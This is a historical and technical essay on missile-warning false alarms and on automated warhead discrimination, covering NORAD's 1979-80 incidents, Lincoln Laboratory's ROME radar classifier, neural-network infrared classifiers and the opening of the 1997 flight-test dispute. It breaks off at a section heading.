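The evidence about Petrov's night is much thinner than for the American incidents, which officials described in memos within hours or days. It comes largely from what he and other officers said years afterwards. Petrov could not order a launch, and his report was advice to his superiors. Had he reported a real attack, they would still have had to decide whether to retaliate for five missiles that no radar had detected. They might have done so in the tense autumn of 1983, but nobody can know. The World's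 *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes further than the evidence allows when it repeats the popular version, in which "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles.

### Whether people saved the day

American officials drew a similar lesson from their own false warnings. After the November warning, Brown told Carter that the system put human judgement "in a position to override computer mistakes". In June he warned that another malfunction might well cause another false alert, but said that "human safeguards" would contain it. In his memo, as quoted by Time, he wrote that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information.

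Brown's assurance ruled out a nuclear launch, but it allowed every movement of forces in June, because bomber engines can be shut down and a command aircraft can be recalled. No computer in the American chain could order a nuclear launch, so the officers on duty were not stopping an attack already in motion when they kept a false report from reaching the people who could have ordered a response.

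They did this well in November 1979 and June 1980, partly because of how the system was designed. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. An officer who doubted NORAD's display could therefore check it against measurements that had not passed through NORAD's computers. Without those direct lines, the officers at SAC could only have compared NORAD's data on their screens with what NORAD staff told them by telephone.

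People also made the false alarms worse. During the conference of 3 June, the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, SAC sent crews to their bombers over a false report almost identical to the one three days earlier. Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An operator who has learned to dismiss strange displays might dismiss a real warning. The senators doubted that any checklist could cover every case.

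The most dramatic American story is doubtful. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, wrote that Brzezinski told him Odom had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Odom reportedly called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dated the episode to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date better fits a call at three in the morning, but NORAD had already judged the information false by then, so the last-minute correction is hard to reconcile with the chronology.

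Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape allowed officials to avoid asking why such small faults could spread so far through the system. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in November 1979 that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had just written to Carter about the danger of such errors. Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control.

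A later argument about using artificial intelligence in missile warning draws on the false alarm of June 1980. On 3 June the officers had sensor data showing no attack, and NORAD was telling them the same, yet a display of random numbers kept them occupied for half an hour. If the screen had instead shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI model, a call to NORAD might not have settled anything if the staff there could not explain how the model had reached it. On this view, a person in the loop guarantees little, and the layout of the network and the assumptions in the procedures matter more than the age of the software. Procedures built around the possibility of an attack at any minute will push people towards treating a false report as real.

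The June 1980 false alarm is good evidence that alert procedures are hard to stop once they begin, but weaker evidence that people believe whatever a screen shows them. Officers rejected the numbers within minutes and spent most of the half hour formally closing the incident. The error also came from a faulty chip, not a classifier, and was easier to detect because the chip sent different numbers to different places. If an AI system misread the same data for every command post, the result would be more like the November 1979 simulation, with a coherent attack on every screen. Officers could still expose the error by checking the sensors directly, as they did in 1979, but only if they still received the underlying measurements separately and could interpret them in the time available.

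## Recognising re-entry vehicles in radar images at Lincoln Laboratory

By the time NORAD's computers produced the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, Lincoln Laboratory had been running discrimination software on live missile flights for seven years. The software had to distinguish re-entry vehicles from everything else that came down with them. The missiles at the laboratory's test range were American, so nobody there had to decide whether an attack was under way, and a wrong answer put no forces on alert.

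### A range full of known objects

In the late 1950s scientists knew little about how objects re-entering the atmosphere appear on radar. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which ran the DEFENDER programme, started a series of measurements called Project PRESS and made Lincoln Laboratory its scientific director. The work went to Kwajalein because the Air Force was already aiming test ICBMs at the atoll from California, 7,000 kilometres away, and the Army planned to test its Nike-Zeus anti-missile system there (Nelson and Roth, 2012, *History of Lincoln Laboratory at the Reagan Test Site*). The laboratory's first radar on the atoll, TRADEX, tracked its first ICBM in June 1962. ALTAIR and the wideband radar ALCOR followed in 1970, and a millimetre-wave radar in 1983.

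In the 1960s, TRADEX became the main source of data for discrimination research because developers of both missiles and missile defences fired into Kwajalein. By 2012 the radars had recorded more than 900 missile tests, and these recordings made up most of the American database on ballistic missiles. They were especially useful for training and testing a classifier because the people who planned a flight knew what was on board, so analysts could match a recording to a known object.

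The laboratory also made some of the objects itself. From 1962 it designed countermeasures to see how well they would work against Soviet defences, and flew them at Kwajalein. They included the first inflatable replica decoys and small radar jammers. In the 1960s it also launched cheap sounding rockets to collect data for discrimination algorithms. The laboratory later took part in reviewing a disputed 1997 flight test.

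All these labels were for American objects. Other radars observed Soviet missiles. One of them, Cobra Dane, began operating in Alaska in 1976 and could observe flights towards Kamchatka. But the Americans had no Soviet payload list to check their observations against, so anyone applying a classifier trained on Kwajalein data to Soviet warheads and decoys would have had much less certain labels for them, or none.

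The algorithms measured different features as the radars changed. Camp and colleagues describe early classifiers that used an object's average and peak radar cross section and its ballistic coefficient. Wideband radar added the object's length, and later methods used its wobble and its size and shape in radar images. Each step needed more computing, and discrimination improved closely in line with computers.

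New algorithms had to pass through stages of testing, including live trials in which they could classify objects without controlling anything. In 1972 the laboratory connected a separate computer to the Kwajalein radars and installed an identical one at its headquarters in Lexington, Massachusetts. Engineers developed algorithms in Lexington on recorded data, then ran the promising ones at Kwajalein during real flights. In 1987 the Kwajalein Discrimination System extended this live testing to images of RVs, producing up to 60 a second for competing algorithms to classify. From the early 2000s, "sidecar" processors read the radars' data without disturbing their normal work.

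The arrangement was a step towards giving algorithms a larger role. Algorithms that did well in the 1970s went into the prototype radar of Site Defense, a system meant to protect missile silos. According to Nelson and Roth, ICBMs fly so much faster than aircraft that such a defence has too little time unless machines identify the targets, allocate the weapons and control the firing.

### Caution at Space Command

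People responsible for warning took a different view of automation. In the 1980s much of the military's interest in artificial intelligence was in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems* (Marsh, 1986) collects reports on dozens of them from a trade newsletter. One report is an interview with John Darrah, chief scientist of the Air Force Space Command, which shared a command post in Cheyenne Mountain with NORAD. Darrah said the command would be "very cautious" about introducing artificial intelligence into early warning and attack assessment.

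His reason was that most of this work was pattern recognition, which the human brain still did best because it was good at processing many things in parallel. The command did not want to mechanise the work too soon and find that it had underestimated the mind. When asked how anyone would certify such software for NORAD, he said it would take new techniques. In the published interview he does not mention the false warnings of a few years earlier, or argue that a person should make the decision even if a machine could make it better. His case for caution would therefore weaken if machines became better at recognising patterns.

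The Air Force was nevertheless building software for warning officers. Its Institute of Technology completed SENTINEL in October 1985. The program used 800 rules to help an officer evaluate several missile launches at once, in situations that might involve 20 countries. It classed each launch as a test, a hostile event or unresolved, summarised a series of intelligence reports as a red, yellow or green condition, and could explain its reasoning in several layers of detail. Its developers wanted to reduce the officer's workload, and built it to work with a simulated command network. Marsh gives no figures for its accuracy.

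Another prototype applied 750 rules to Soviet space launches. It suggested whether a launch was an anti-satellite weapon, a military payload or a commercial one, and had to do so quickly in case the launch was hostile. Captain Gregory Swietek of the Air Force Systems Command expected it to be in use within three years, but only to assist a human analyst. A related project was to flag launches that departed slightly from established patterns or used new orbits. (The guide's entry on "missile defense" turns out to be about advising pilots on how to evade missiles and other threats.)

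Some of the strongest doubts in the guide came from people who worked on these systems. Mike McCown, of an Air Force research centre, complained that an expert system could not handle an input missing from its knowledge base, even one very similar to something already there, unless someone gave it instructions for doing so. Swietek said that no hardware could yet run such software in real time. Both problems matter in discrimination because an attacker can send objects that the defence has never seen, and the defence has only minutes to sort them.

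### From moving echoes to a model

Lincoln Laboratory tackled both problems with ROME, the Radar Object Modeling Environment. Aull, Gabel and Goblick described it in *Real-Time Radar Image Understanding* (1992) as the first program to use artificial intelligence to analyse radar images and recognise RVs automatically. The Army and the Air Force paid for the work.

ROME was meant to recognise an RV above the atmosphere, where its path does not distinguish it from other objects, so the program relied on an object's structure and on how it spun and wobbled. Standard pattern-matching methods worked poorly on sequences of noisy images of a three-dimensional body, but human analysts could use such images to work out how the reflecting points were moving. The designers set out to automate the analysts' procedures.

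The images were range-Doppler images, which a wideband radar builds from the range and frequency shift of a turning object's echoes. Suppose a vehicle spins about its long axis at Ω radians per second, and the radar sees that axis at an angle κ. Take one reflecting point as a reference, and a second that lies a distance d from it along the axis and ρ to the side. The difference in their distances from the radar is

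r(t) = d cos κ + ρ sin κ sin(Ωt),

and the difference in the frequency of their echoes is

f(t) = (2ρΩ / λ) sin κ cos(Ωt),

where λ is the radar's wavelength. With range plotted against frequency, the second point traces an ellipse once in every turn. The centre of the ellipse depends on d and its size on ρ, so the ellipse shows where on the body the point sits.

The frequency is useful because it reveals motion too small to show clearly in the range measurements. If the point is 30 centimetres from the axis of a vehicle that turns once a second, and ALCOR observes the vehicle at 45 degrees, the point's distance from the radar varies by only 21 centimetres either way. ALCOR's half-metre range resolution would largely hide this. But at ALCOR's wavelength of 5.3 centimetres, the echo's frequency varies by about 50 hertz either way, which the radar can measure by comparing successive pulses.

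Some reflecting points, such as attachment points, are fixed to one side of the body and turn with it, disappearing when the body hides them from the radar. Aull and colleagues call these spinning scatterers. The nose, the joints between sections and the rear edge look the same from every side, so their echoes stay in place while the vehicle turns. These are called slipping scatterers because the reflection seems to slip round the body. Their echoes move mainly when the vehicle wobbles.

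ROME first sorts the echoes by range to separate the rear echoes from those of the nose and joints. It then searches the rear echoes for spinning scatterers. The frequency of each scatterer's echo should trace a sine wave over time, with gaps when the body hides the scatterer. When several waves overlap, with noise added and some detections missing, the plot looks like a tangle of dots.

To pull out one wave, ROME can start from three successive dots near a peak. Evenly spaced samples of a sine wave satisfy

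y_k − a·y_{k−1} + y_{k−2} = 0, where a = 2 cos(2π / T),

and T is the number of images in one turn. Frequency shifts of 35, 50 and 35 hertz, for instance, give a = 1.4, which means about eight images per turn. ROME predicts where the next dot should fall, adds the dot it finds there and recalculates the period. When the wave breaks off, it jumps ahead by one period, makes a fresh fit and checks that the two fits agree. It then removes every dot that the wave explains and starts again on those left over.

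This method can lose track of the wave if the vehicle wobbles or too many dots are missing, so ROME has two others. One searches the whole plot for the nearly straight middle sections of the waves, which should be parallel and regularly spaced. The other finds the time shift at which the pattern best matches itself, then overlays successive turns so that faint waves stand out. Another routine compares the results and keeps the best fit. The dots that don't fit any wave are either noise or slipping scatterers, and ROME uses the slipping scatterers to estimate the wobble.

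These routines share a "blackboard", an area of memory where each writes its results. A routine runs once the blackboard holds the results it needs, and a scheduler sets the order when several are ready. The program stops when no routine can add anything more. Different analysts could write separate routines and add them without rebuilding the rest. SENTINEL had the same structure.

### A catalogue of parts

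The result is a description made of parts and links, which computer scientists call a semantic network. Aull and colleagues use the example of a hammer, which has a handle and a head, and the head has a claw and a face. The lengths and weights of these parts distinguish one kind of hammer from another. In ROME's description of an RV, the parts are reflecting points and rings, and the links give their relative positions. The description can also include details of each part, such as its radar cross section, and it lists the spin rate as a property of the whole vehicle.

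ROME stores known vehicles in a catalogue in the same form. To identify a new object, it pairs the parts of the new model with those of each catalogue model and measures how closely their properties agree. A catalogue model gains points for each closest match and loses points for parts that appear in only one of the two models. ROME selects the catalogue model with the highest total, or reports the object as unrecognised if no model comes close enough.

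Unlike Weiner and Rocklin's likelihood ratio, a catalogue does not require statistics on decoys. But a match shows only that an object resembles something known. A warhead hidden in a balloon and a new kind of decoy should both come out as unrecognised. The defence would still have to decide whether to fire at an unrecognised object, and Aull and colleagues propose no rule for that decision.

People decided what went into the catalogue. From the models that ROME had derived from recordings of an object, an operator selected acceptable ones as training examples, along with counterexamples. Experts did not always agree, so ROME merged the chosen examples and gave each part a weight equal to the share of examples in which it appeared. A joint found in three of four examples would have a weight of 0.75.

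People could also read ROME's results, because its screen showed the radar data, the measurements derived from them, a simple outline drawing of the vehicle and the contents of the blackboard. An analyst who doubted an identification could look for the reflecting points behind it. Aull and colleagues wrote that the model held the kind of information one analyst would pass to another in words. They valued this readability partly because analysts who worked through data by hand on the same screen could learn how to write better routines. They did not present it as a safeguard or say that a person should approve each identification.

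### One error in 48

The test used recordings from seven missions, covering six types of RV. Aull and colleagues cut the recordings into 48 segments and used ROME to build a model from each. They then removed one segment at a time, rebuilt its catalogue entry without it and used ROME to identify the removed segment. ROME identified 47 of the 48 correctly.

| Vehicle type | Missions | Segments | Correct | Source of the catalogue entry |
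|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Same mission |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Same mission |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Same mission, in two entries |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 16 | The other mission |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Same mission |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Same mission |

ROME's only error was classifying a type 6 segment as type 5. Nearly all the correct matches scored well above all the incorrect ones. The designers had not tuned the program to these vehicles and changed only the catalogue when they added new ones.

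The result is less general than the score of 47 out of 48 makes it seem, because for five of the six types the catalogue entry came from other segments of the same mission. In those cases, ROME was recognising a vehicle it had already seen slightly earlier or later in the same flight. Type 4 is better evidence, because ROME identified all 16 segments using an entry built from a different mission. Type 3's nine segments, all from a single mission, fell into two groups so distinct that the vehicle needed two catalogue entries.

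The sample was also small. Even if the 48 segments had been independent, one error would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 11 per cent. But they came from only seven missions, so the real uncertainty is larger. Aull and colleagues called the results preliminary and wanted several missions for every type.

More important for missile defence, every object in the test was an RV. The program sorted one type of RV from another and never had to reject decoys or debris. The test therefore does not measure the rate of leakage (warheads missed) or false alarms (other objects taken for warheads). Aull and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination was a main goal and that ROME still had to be tested against decoys and the other objects that fly with a warhead. They also did not test it on an object missing from the catalogue. They thought a score threshold would work for labelling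 such objects "unrecognised", because of the gap between the scores of right and wrong matches, but they had not shown that it would.

### From 45 seconds to less than one

ROME's first version took 45 seconds to process one second of radar data on a workstation built for LISP, the usual language of artificial intelligence at the time. At that speed, it would have fallen further behind the radar with every new object. The designers aimed to make it a hundred times faster, to leave a margin for difficult data.

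A hundred such workstations, each taking a different stretch of data, could have kept up with the radar. But each would still have taken 100 to 200 seconds to process two seconds of data, too long for a defence that needs a quick answer. Faster arithmetic alone was not enough either, because 10 to 25 per cent of the running time went on handling symbols, such as the parts and links of a model, rather than on numerical work. A processor that did arithmetic 20 times as fast would speed up the whole program only about fivefold.

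The laboratory's MX-1 computer had 16 processors, each with a separate chip for fast arithmetic. One processor took 54 seconds to process a second of data, and all 16 together took 4.3. Moving the heaviest calculations to the arithmetic chips reduced the time to 1.3 seconds, still slightly too slow. At that point six processors were faster than 16, because the additional ones added more time in passing data than they saved in calculation. The designers therefore divided the machine into four groups of four processors and gave each group a different stretch of data. This reduced the time to about 0.6 seconds per second of data, and the machine produced an answer on a two-second recording within five seconds.

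This was fast enough to keep up with one continuous stream of data, once another computer had turned the raw radar signals into a list of bright points in each image. At two seconds per object, the radar would need more than three minutes to look once at each object in a cloud of 100. A larger catalogue would also slow the matching. Aull and colleagues wanted a larger catalogue that could be updated during operation, and a more powerful computer to handle many objects in real time. They also suggested looking at an object, processing the data and looking again before deciding what it was.

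The speed also limits how much the readable model could help a human supervisor, who might have time to check one surprising identification but could hardly review a hundred. ROME remained advisory, since it produced scores and controlled no weapon. Its designers wrote about making it more effective for missile defence and offered no argument for keeping it advisory.

### Automating the test range

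The staff who ran the Kwajalein radars also had difficulty with large numbers of objects. In *The TRADEX Multitarget Tracker* (1992), Meurer described a typical test in which one missile released eight re-entry vehicles. TRADEX could detect them about 12 minutes before they re-entered the atmosphere. Its operators moved the beam from one object to the next and identified each by its path and radar signature, a process that usually took 10 to 12 minutes. Exploded bolts, springs and other debris added to the work, and if a test departed from its plan, the operators could run out of time.

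The new tracker could follow up to 63 objects in the beam at once, which spared the operators most of this searching. The control centre was being upgraded, and Meurer expected that after the upgrade a computer would combine the data and identify the objects in place of the operators.

People were still identifying the objects 24 years later, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Adding Automation and Decision Support Capabilities at the Reagan Test Site* (2016). (The range had been renamed after President Reagan in 1999.) Operators relied on their knowledge of the planned flight and on rules of thumb from earlier flights, such as the usual spacing between objects. The laboratory was developing a system called RADS (Reagan Test Site Automation and Decision Support) to take over part of their work.

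Its designers divided the work by how well they could define it. The software would carry out tasks that followed clear rules, such as using a set radar waveform for a set period. For tasks that called for judgement, such as choosing a contingency plan after more or fewer objects appeared than expected, it would help the operator decide.

RADS would automate some decisions that had required judgement. Before a flight, a planner would specify what data to collect on each object and how important they were, but would no longer say which radar should collect them. During the flight, the software would merge the many tracks of each object into one and identify the object using the operators' rules of thumb. It would then work out what stage the test had reached, estimate the value of each possible assignment and send the radars their tasks, revising the plan as events changed. Nelson and Roth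 describe a partial precedent, a demonstration in November 2008 in which computers took a Kwajalein radar off its routine watch on satellites, had it track a newly launched missile and then returned it to its earlier task.

Operators could override RADS's automated functions. To help them judge when to step in, displays would compare the expected and actual paths and numbers of objects, and show how likely the test was to collect the data it needed. RADS was therefore designed to assign radars under operators' supervision. It would only advise them on which contingency plan to choose.

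MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave a practical reason for both kinds of help. Tests had become more complicated, with several weapon systems making intercepts at the same time, and an operator under stress might point a radar at an unimportant object and lose data on an important one. The laboratory's project page, *Reagan Test Range Automation and Decision Support*, gives the same reason. Neither this argument nor Darrah's depends on who ought to be responsible for a decision. Darrah had wanted people to keep the work of warning because they were better at recognising patterns, while engineers at the range gave work to software because people could no longer keep up with it.

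The 2016 description covers a system still in development and gives no error rates. RADS also had information that a missile defence could not rely on having. The planners knew what the missile carried, and the software could use beacons on some of the objects, or flight measurements they sent back, to identify them.

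## A neural network for telling warheads from hot debris at Johns Hopkins

ROME used a powerful ground radar's images of one object at a time. An interceptor in the last half-minute of its flight has much less information, because its infrared sensor records each object as a single point of light. Resch (1998), in *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments*, trained a neural network to find the RV among such points. A neural network is a program that learns to classify from labelled examples by adjusting numerical weights, instead of following rules like those in SENTINEL. Resch worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, on defences against theatre missiles, which have a shorter range than ICBMs.

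### Small and hot, or large and cool

The missile in Resch's study separates into an RV, an empty booster, an attitude control module and small debris such as bolts and bands. Pieces of solid fuel also rattle around inside the tank until they are small enough to escape through ports that help pull the booster away from the RV. They come out at about 1,500 kelvin, no longer burning, and slowly cool.

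The sensor begins observing about 30 seconds before impact, from roughly 100 kilometres away. At that distance even the booster fills only part of one pixel. An object looks brighter if it is larger, because it fills more of the pixel, or if it is hotter, so a small, hot fuel fragment can look like a large, cool missile part. Tumbling makes objects even harder to tell apart, because a long object seen end-on can look smaller than a short one seen from the side.

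Measuring brightness in two infrared bands separates hot objects from big ones. By Planck's law, each unit of a surface's area gives off energy at wavelength λ and temperature T in proportion to

M(λ, T) = 1 / [λ⁵ (exp(c₂ / λT) − 1)],

where c₂ is a constant. Suppose a fuel fragment is at 800 kelvin and a warhead at 300, and their surfaces radiate equally well. At 10 micrometres, the fragment gives off 24 times as much per unit of area, so it matches the warhead's brightness with a twenty-fourth of the area. At 8 micrometres the factor is 47, and the same fragment looks twice as bright as the warhead. Changing an object's size or distance alters both bands equally, while changing its temperature alters the balance between them.

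Resch modelled a sensor with two bands between 7 and 11 micrometres, similar to one then being designed for a kill vehicle. In one band, her simulated fuel fragments overlapped with the missile parts. When she plotted one band against the other, the two groups separated clearly.

The missile parts themselves are closer in temperature, so she relied on how their brightness changed over three seconds. An object's temperature T follows

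m c (dT/dt) = power absorbed − power emitted,

where m is its mass and c its specific heat, the energy needed to warm each kilogram by one degree. A dense warhead has a lot of mass behind each square metre of surface and cools slowly, while a hollow tank cools faster. Wang and Yang (2011), in *Exo-atmospheric target discrimination using probabilistic neural network*, estimate that a warhead can take many hours to settle at a steady temperature in space, but a balloon only minutes.

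### Ratios, logarithms and memory

Resch's network compares the brightness of each piece with that of every other piece. For piece p, another piece n and band w, the input is

i = R_p,w(t) / mean R_n,w,

where R_p,w(t) is the brightness of p at time t and the lower term is the average brightness of n over the three seconds. Suppose the RV reads 6 units in one band and the booster averages 24. The ratio is 6/24, or 0.25. If both objects were twice as far away, each would look a quarter as bright, and the ratio would still be 0.25. If the RV then turned and its reading rose to 9, the ratio would become 0.375.

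The ratios in Resch's data ran from a thousandth to a thousand, a range too wide for a network to handle easily, so she took their logarithms. In base 10, a ratio of 0.25 becomes −0.6 and a ratio of 100 becomes 2. Doubling the brightness adds 0.3 anywhere on the scale.

Ratios cancel out the distance to the objects, but not the interceptor's approach during the measurement. In three seconds the interceptor would close from 100 kilometres to about 90, which would raise every piece's ratios by the same proportion, nearly a quarter.

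The network takes a reading every 0.3 seconds, 11 in all. Its first layer holds the inputs, a hidden layer combines them, and an output layer gives a score for each possible label. Unlike an ordinary network, a time-delay network also keeps earlier values. Each hidden unit h adds up

S_h(t) = Σ_d Σ_i W_h,i,d · a_i(t − dΔt),

where a_i is an input, d is the number of steps back, Δt is 0.3 seconds and W is a weight. An S-shaped function then limits the result, and the output layer repeats the process with the hidden units' values. The final score depends on the current reading and the six before it. In training, the program compares its scores with the right answers, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It starts doing so only at the seventh reading, 1.8 seconds into the observation.

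Resch divided the work between two such networks. The first removed the hot fuel fragments. It handled nine pieces, five of them fuel fragments, so it took 16 inputs for each piece, eight ratios in each of two bands. The second took six inputs for each of the remaining four pieces, scored the piece for each of four labels (RV, booster, control module and separation debris), and chose the label with the highest score.

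### Ninety simulated scenarios

All the infrared data came from simulations, although the model of the fuel fragments drew on measurements that Lincoln Laboratory had analysed. Resch generated 90 scenarios with different spins, wobbles and intercept altitudes. She also varied whether the missile was at the upper or lower end of its likely temperature range, whether its motor fired once or twice, and whether the RV's axis was off by one degree. She added noise, including a random change of up to 7.5 per cent in each reading.

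She then trained the networks on 89 scenarios, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this until each scenario had been the test case once. The results below are for the later readings, when the networks had enough history.

| Piece | First network (hot debris) | Second network (missile parts) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fragments | Over 95% recognised | Those missed scored highest as booster or control module |
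| RV | Never called hot debris | 97% recognised, 3% called control module |
| Booster | Up to 5% called hot debris | Confused with control module, never called RV |
| Control module | Never called hot debris | Confused with booster, never called RV |
| Separation debris | Never called hot debris | About 5% called RV |

Resch reports 3 per cent leakage, or about three of the 90 RVs, and 5 per cent false alarms. Her summary loosely defines the false-alarm rate as the percentage of cases in which the program identified a non-RV as an RV, but the detailed results show that the 5 per cent is a share of separation-debris inputs only, at the later readings. At the early readings, the program identified about 35 per cent of those inputs as RVs. Only one of the eight harmless pieces in each scenario was separation debris, so the 5 per cent amounts to about 0.6 per cent of all harmless pieces.

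Confusing the booster with the control module does little harm if the only aim is to find the RV. The three missed RVs matter more, but three errors are too few to estimate the leakage rate precisely. Even if the 90 scenarios were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The roughly 5,000 data points that Resch mentions do not narrow this range much, because many came from the same scenario. The scenarios were also closely related. The three either-or choices gave eight combinations in equal proportions, so each test scenario had about ten others in the training set with the same combination.

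Resch also tried an ordinary network with no memory. It removed the fuel fragments about as well, which makes sense because a hot object can be recognized immediately from the balance between bands. It failed on the missile parts. For an RV, no label scored clearly above the rest and the highest score was usually below 0.5, while the time-delay network gave the RV label at least 0.7.

The comparison shows that the network needed readings over time, but it does not establish Resch's conclusion that cooling was the useful change. An empty aluminium tank at 400 kelvin, with a dark surface and walls two millimetres thick, would cool by less than one kelvin in three seconds and dim by about 1 per cent, far less than the noise in a single reading. Tumbling changes brightness much more. Resch notes that over three seconds the larger pieces tend to look brighter despite moments at an unfavourable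 angle. Her network may therefore have gained more from averaging over the tumbling than from measuring the cooling.

### Decoys, extra fragments and real data

Resch did not test the networks on decoys designed to look like an RV. Every harmless object in her scenarios was there by accident. A heated decoy could match a warhead's temperature and stay at it, which would remove two of the differences she relied on.

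She also kept the number of pieces fixed. A network could handle ten pieces instead of nine, but it would need 18 inputs and would have to be retrained. A real missile may release any number of fuel fragments, and the defence cannot count them in advance. The second network has the same problem if the first makes a mistake. If the first network recognised 95 per cent of fragments and its errors were independent, it would miss at least one of five in nearly a quarter of scenarios, and the second network, which has room for four pieces, would receive five or more. If the first network removed the booster by mistake, the second would lose a ratio that it had learned to use. Resch checked that the second network did not classify the fragments it received as RVs, but she did not check how an extra or missing piece would affect its recognition of the real RV. She also assumed that the interceptor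 could follow each piece from one reading to the next without mixing them up.

She also did not use infrared data measured during a flight, but she recommended doing so in further tests. A disputed American test had recorded such data the year before. Later researchers also relied on simulations. In China, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2010), in *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Infrared Ballistic Space Target*, reported good results on simulated signals with a network that fed its outputs back into itself. *Recurrent neural networks for discrimination of exo-atmospheric targets* (2019) also used modelled targets.

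Wang and Yang added balloon decoys and wrote that suitable measured data were not available. They estimated temperature from 12 infrared bands instead of two, because a two-band estimate is wrong when a surface radiates better in one band than in the other. They classified each object by its temperature and the product of its area and emissivity, which is how well its surface radiates. Their method identified 74 per cent of warheads when the periodic variation in an object's brightness was about as strong as the noise, and 99 per cent when the variation had three times the power of the noise.

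Those figures probably overstate how well the method would work in combat. The simulated warheads started at 700 kelvin and the balloons at 300, a difference an attacker could reduce. The researchers also used all 100 simulated signals for each type of object to build the classifier, and they describe no separate test set.

### Learning how far to look back

Resch had worked on the same problem earlier, in *Target Discrimination with Neural Networks* (Lin, Dayhoff and Resch, 1995), which compared a time-delay network with an adaptive one. The designer of a time-delay network fixes how far back it looks, and training adjusts only the weights. In the adaptive network, training also adjusts the delays. *The Adaptive Time-Delay Neural Network*, a University of Maryland dissertation, had developed the adaptive design for signals in general, including chaotic ones, with missile parts as one application.

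Both networks distinguished warheads from other missile parts in simulations with different viewing angles and tumbling. Lin and colleagues found that the adaptive network generalised better from a limited set of training examples and coped with changed conditions after training on noisy data. Resch's 1998 network still used fixed delays. Her paper does not compare it with the adaptive version, so it does not show whether learned delays would have reduced the 3 per cent leakage.

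### A classifier built from models of the objects

Silberman, a colleague at the same laboratory, took a more traditional approach in *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, published in the same issue of its journal. Silberman first described each object's shape, mass, surface and motion. A simulation turned these descriptions into the signals that an interceptor's infrared sensor would record, including noise. Silberman then chose features by hand to summarise the signals, whereas Resch's network learned its own combinations from the brightness ratios.

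In Silberman's main example, five seconds of data gave 100 readings, which he reduced to three numbers. The first was average brightness. The control module was about as warm as the reentry vehicle (RV) but larger, so it looked brighter. The second was the size of the fluctuations relative to the average, which was greater for the tumbling module than for an RV steadied by its spin. The third was the strongest frequency in the signal. The RV wobbled about once every two seconds and spun two and a half times a second, while the module tumbled about once a second. Noise hid the slow wobble in two of the five RV signals, so Silberman recommended using frequency together with the other features.

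He fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class and scored objects by the same likelihood ratio that Weiner and Rocklin used. But his program did not fire at everything above a threshold. The theatre missiles he considered carried one RV each, and a kill vehicle can hit only one object, so the program chose the object with the highest score. The probability of choosing wrongly between one RV and one harmless object is then

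P(error) = (number of pairs in which the harmless object scores higher) / (number of possible pairs).

Silberman illustrated this with six RV points and ten harmless ones drawn from two overlapping distributions. The harmless object scored higher in nine of the 60 pairs, an error of 15 per cent. A threshold set to make both kinds of error equally common would have misjudged a third of each class. As he added harmless objects, the error approached 50 per cent but went no higher, because three of the six RV points scored above every harmless one. He conceded that this limit might come from the small sample. He also warned against relying on the k factor, which gives the right error rate only for bell curves of equal width and a threshold set in advance. His program had no such threshold and chose the highest-scoring object.

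His method exposes a gap in Resch's results. Her second network labelled each piece separately, so it could label two pieces as RVs, or none. Her figures imply that the RV was the only missile part labelled an RV in at least 92 per cent of scenarios. In the others, an interceptor would need another rule, such as choosing the piece with the highest RV score, and she does not report how often such a rule would have picked the wrong object.

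Silberman's approach also makes it easier to check assumptions, such as the spin rate or surface coating, and to calculate how changing either affects the error. Neural networks can draw more complicated boundaries between classes, but Silberman warned that they may fit the training examples too closely and then fail on slightly different data. His own error rates depend just as much on the simulation, because the calculation cannot correct for any variation in real objects that the simulation leaves out. Flight measurements would be more believable, but each flight shows only one version of an attack, so he favoured simulations that engineers had checked against tests.

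Both classifiers came from development studies for interceptors that would choose a target by themselves. Silberman expected the interceptor's processor to store the models and evaluate them in real time, which limited how complicated they could be. Neither he nor Resch gives an operator a part in the choice or explains why not. Lack of time is a likely reason, since Resch's three seconds of readings would leave 27 seconds to choose an object and steer into it.

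## The dispute over a 1997 missile-defence flight test

In 1997, a year before Resch and Silberman published their work on simulated signals, the United States recorded real ones by flying an infrared sensor past a mock warhead and nine decoys. The contractors reported that their software had picked out the warhead from the recording. Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom one of the contractors had fired, and Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), accused the contractors of misrepresenting what the software could do. Inquiries continued until 2007.

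Integrated Flight Test 1A, flown on 24 June 1997, was part of a competition to build the kill vehicle for the system now called GMD. Boeing supplied the sensor, and its subcontractor TRW was writing the discrimination software. The sensor rode on a separate launch vehicle and was not meant to hit anything. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a review of the allegations for two members of Congress, officials saw the flight as an early experiment to collect data and see whether the sensor worked in space. They decided only just before the flight to try TRW's software on the recorded data afterwards. Boeing later selected a rival's kill vehicle, and TRW's work ended in 2000, so its software did not go into the interceptors the United States deployed.

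### Comparing signals with expected values

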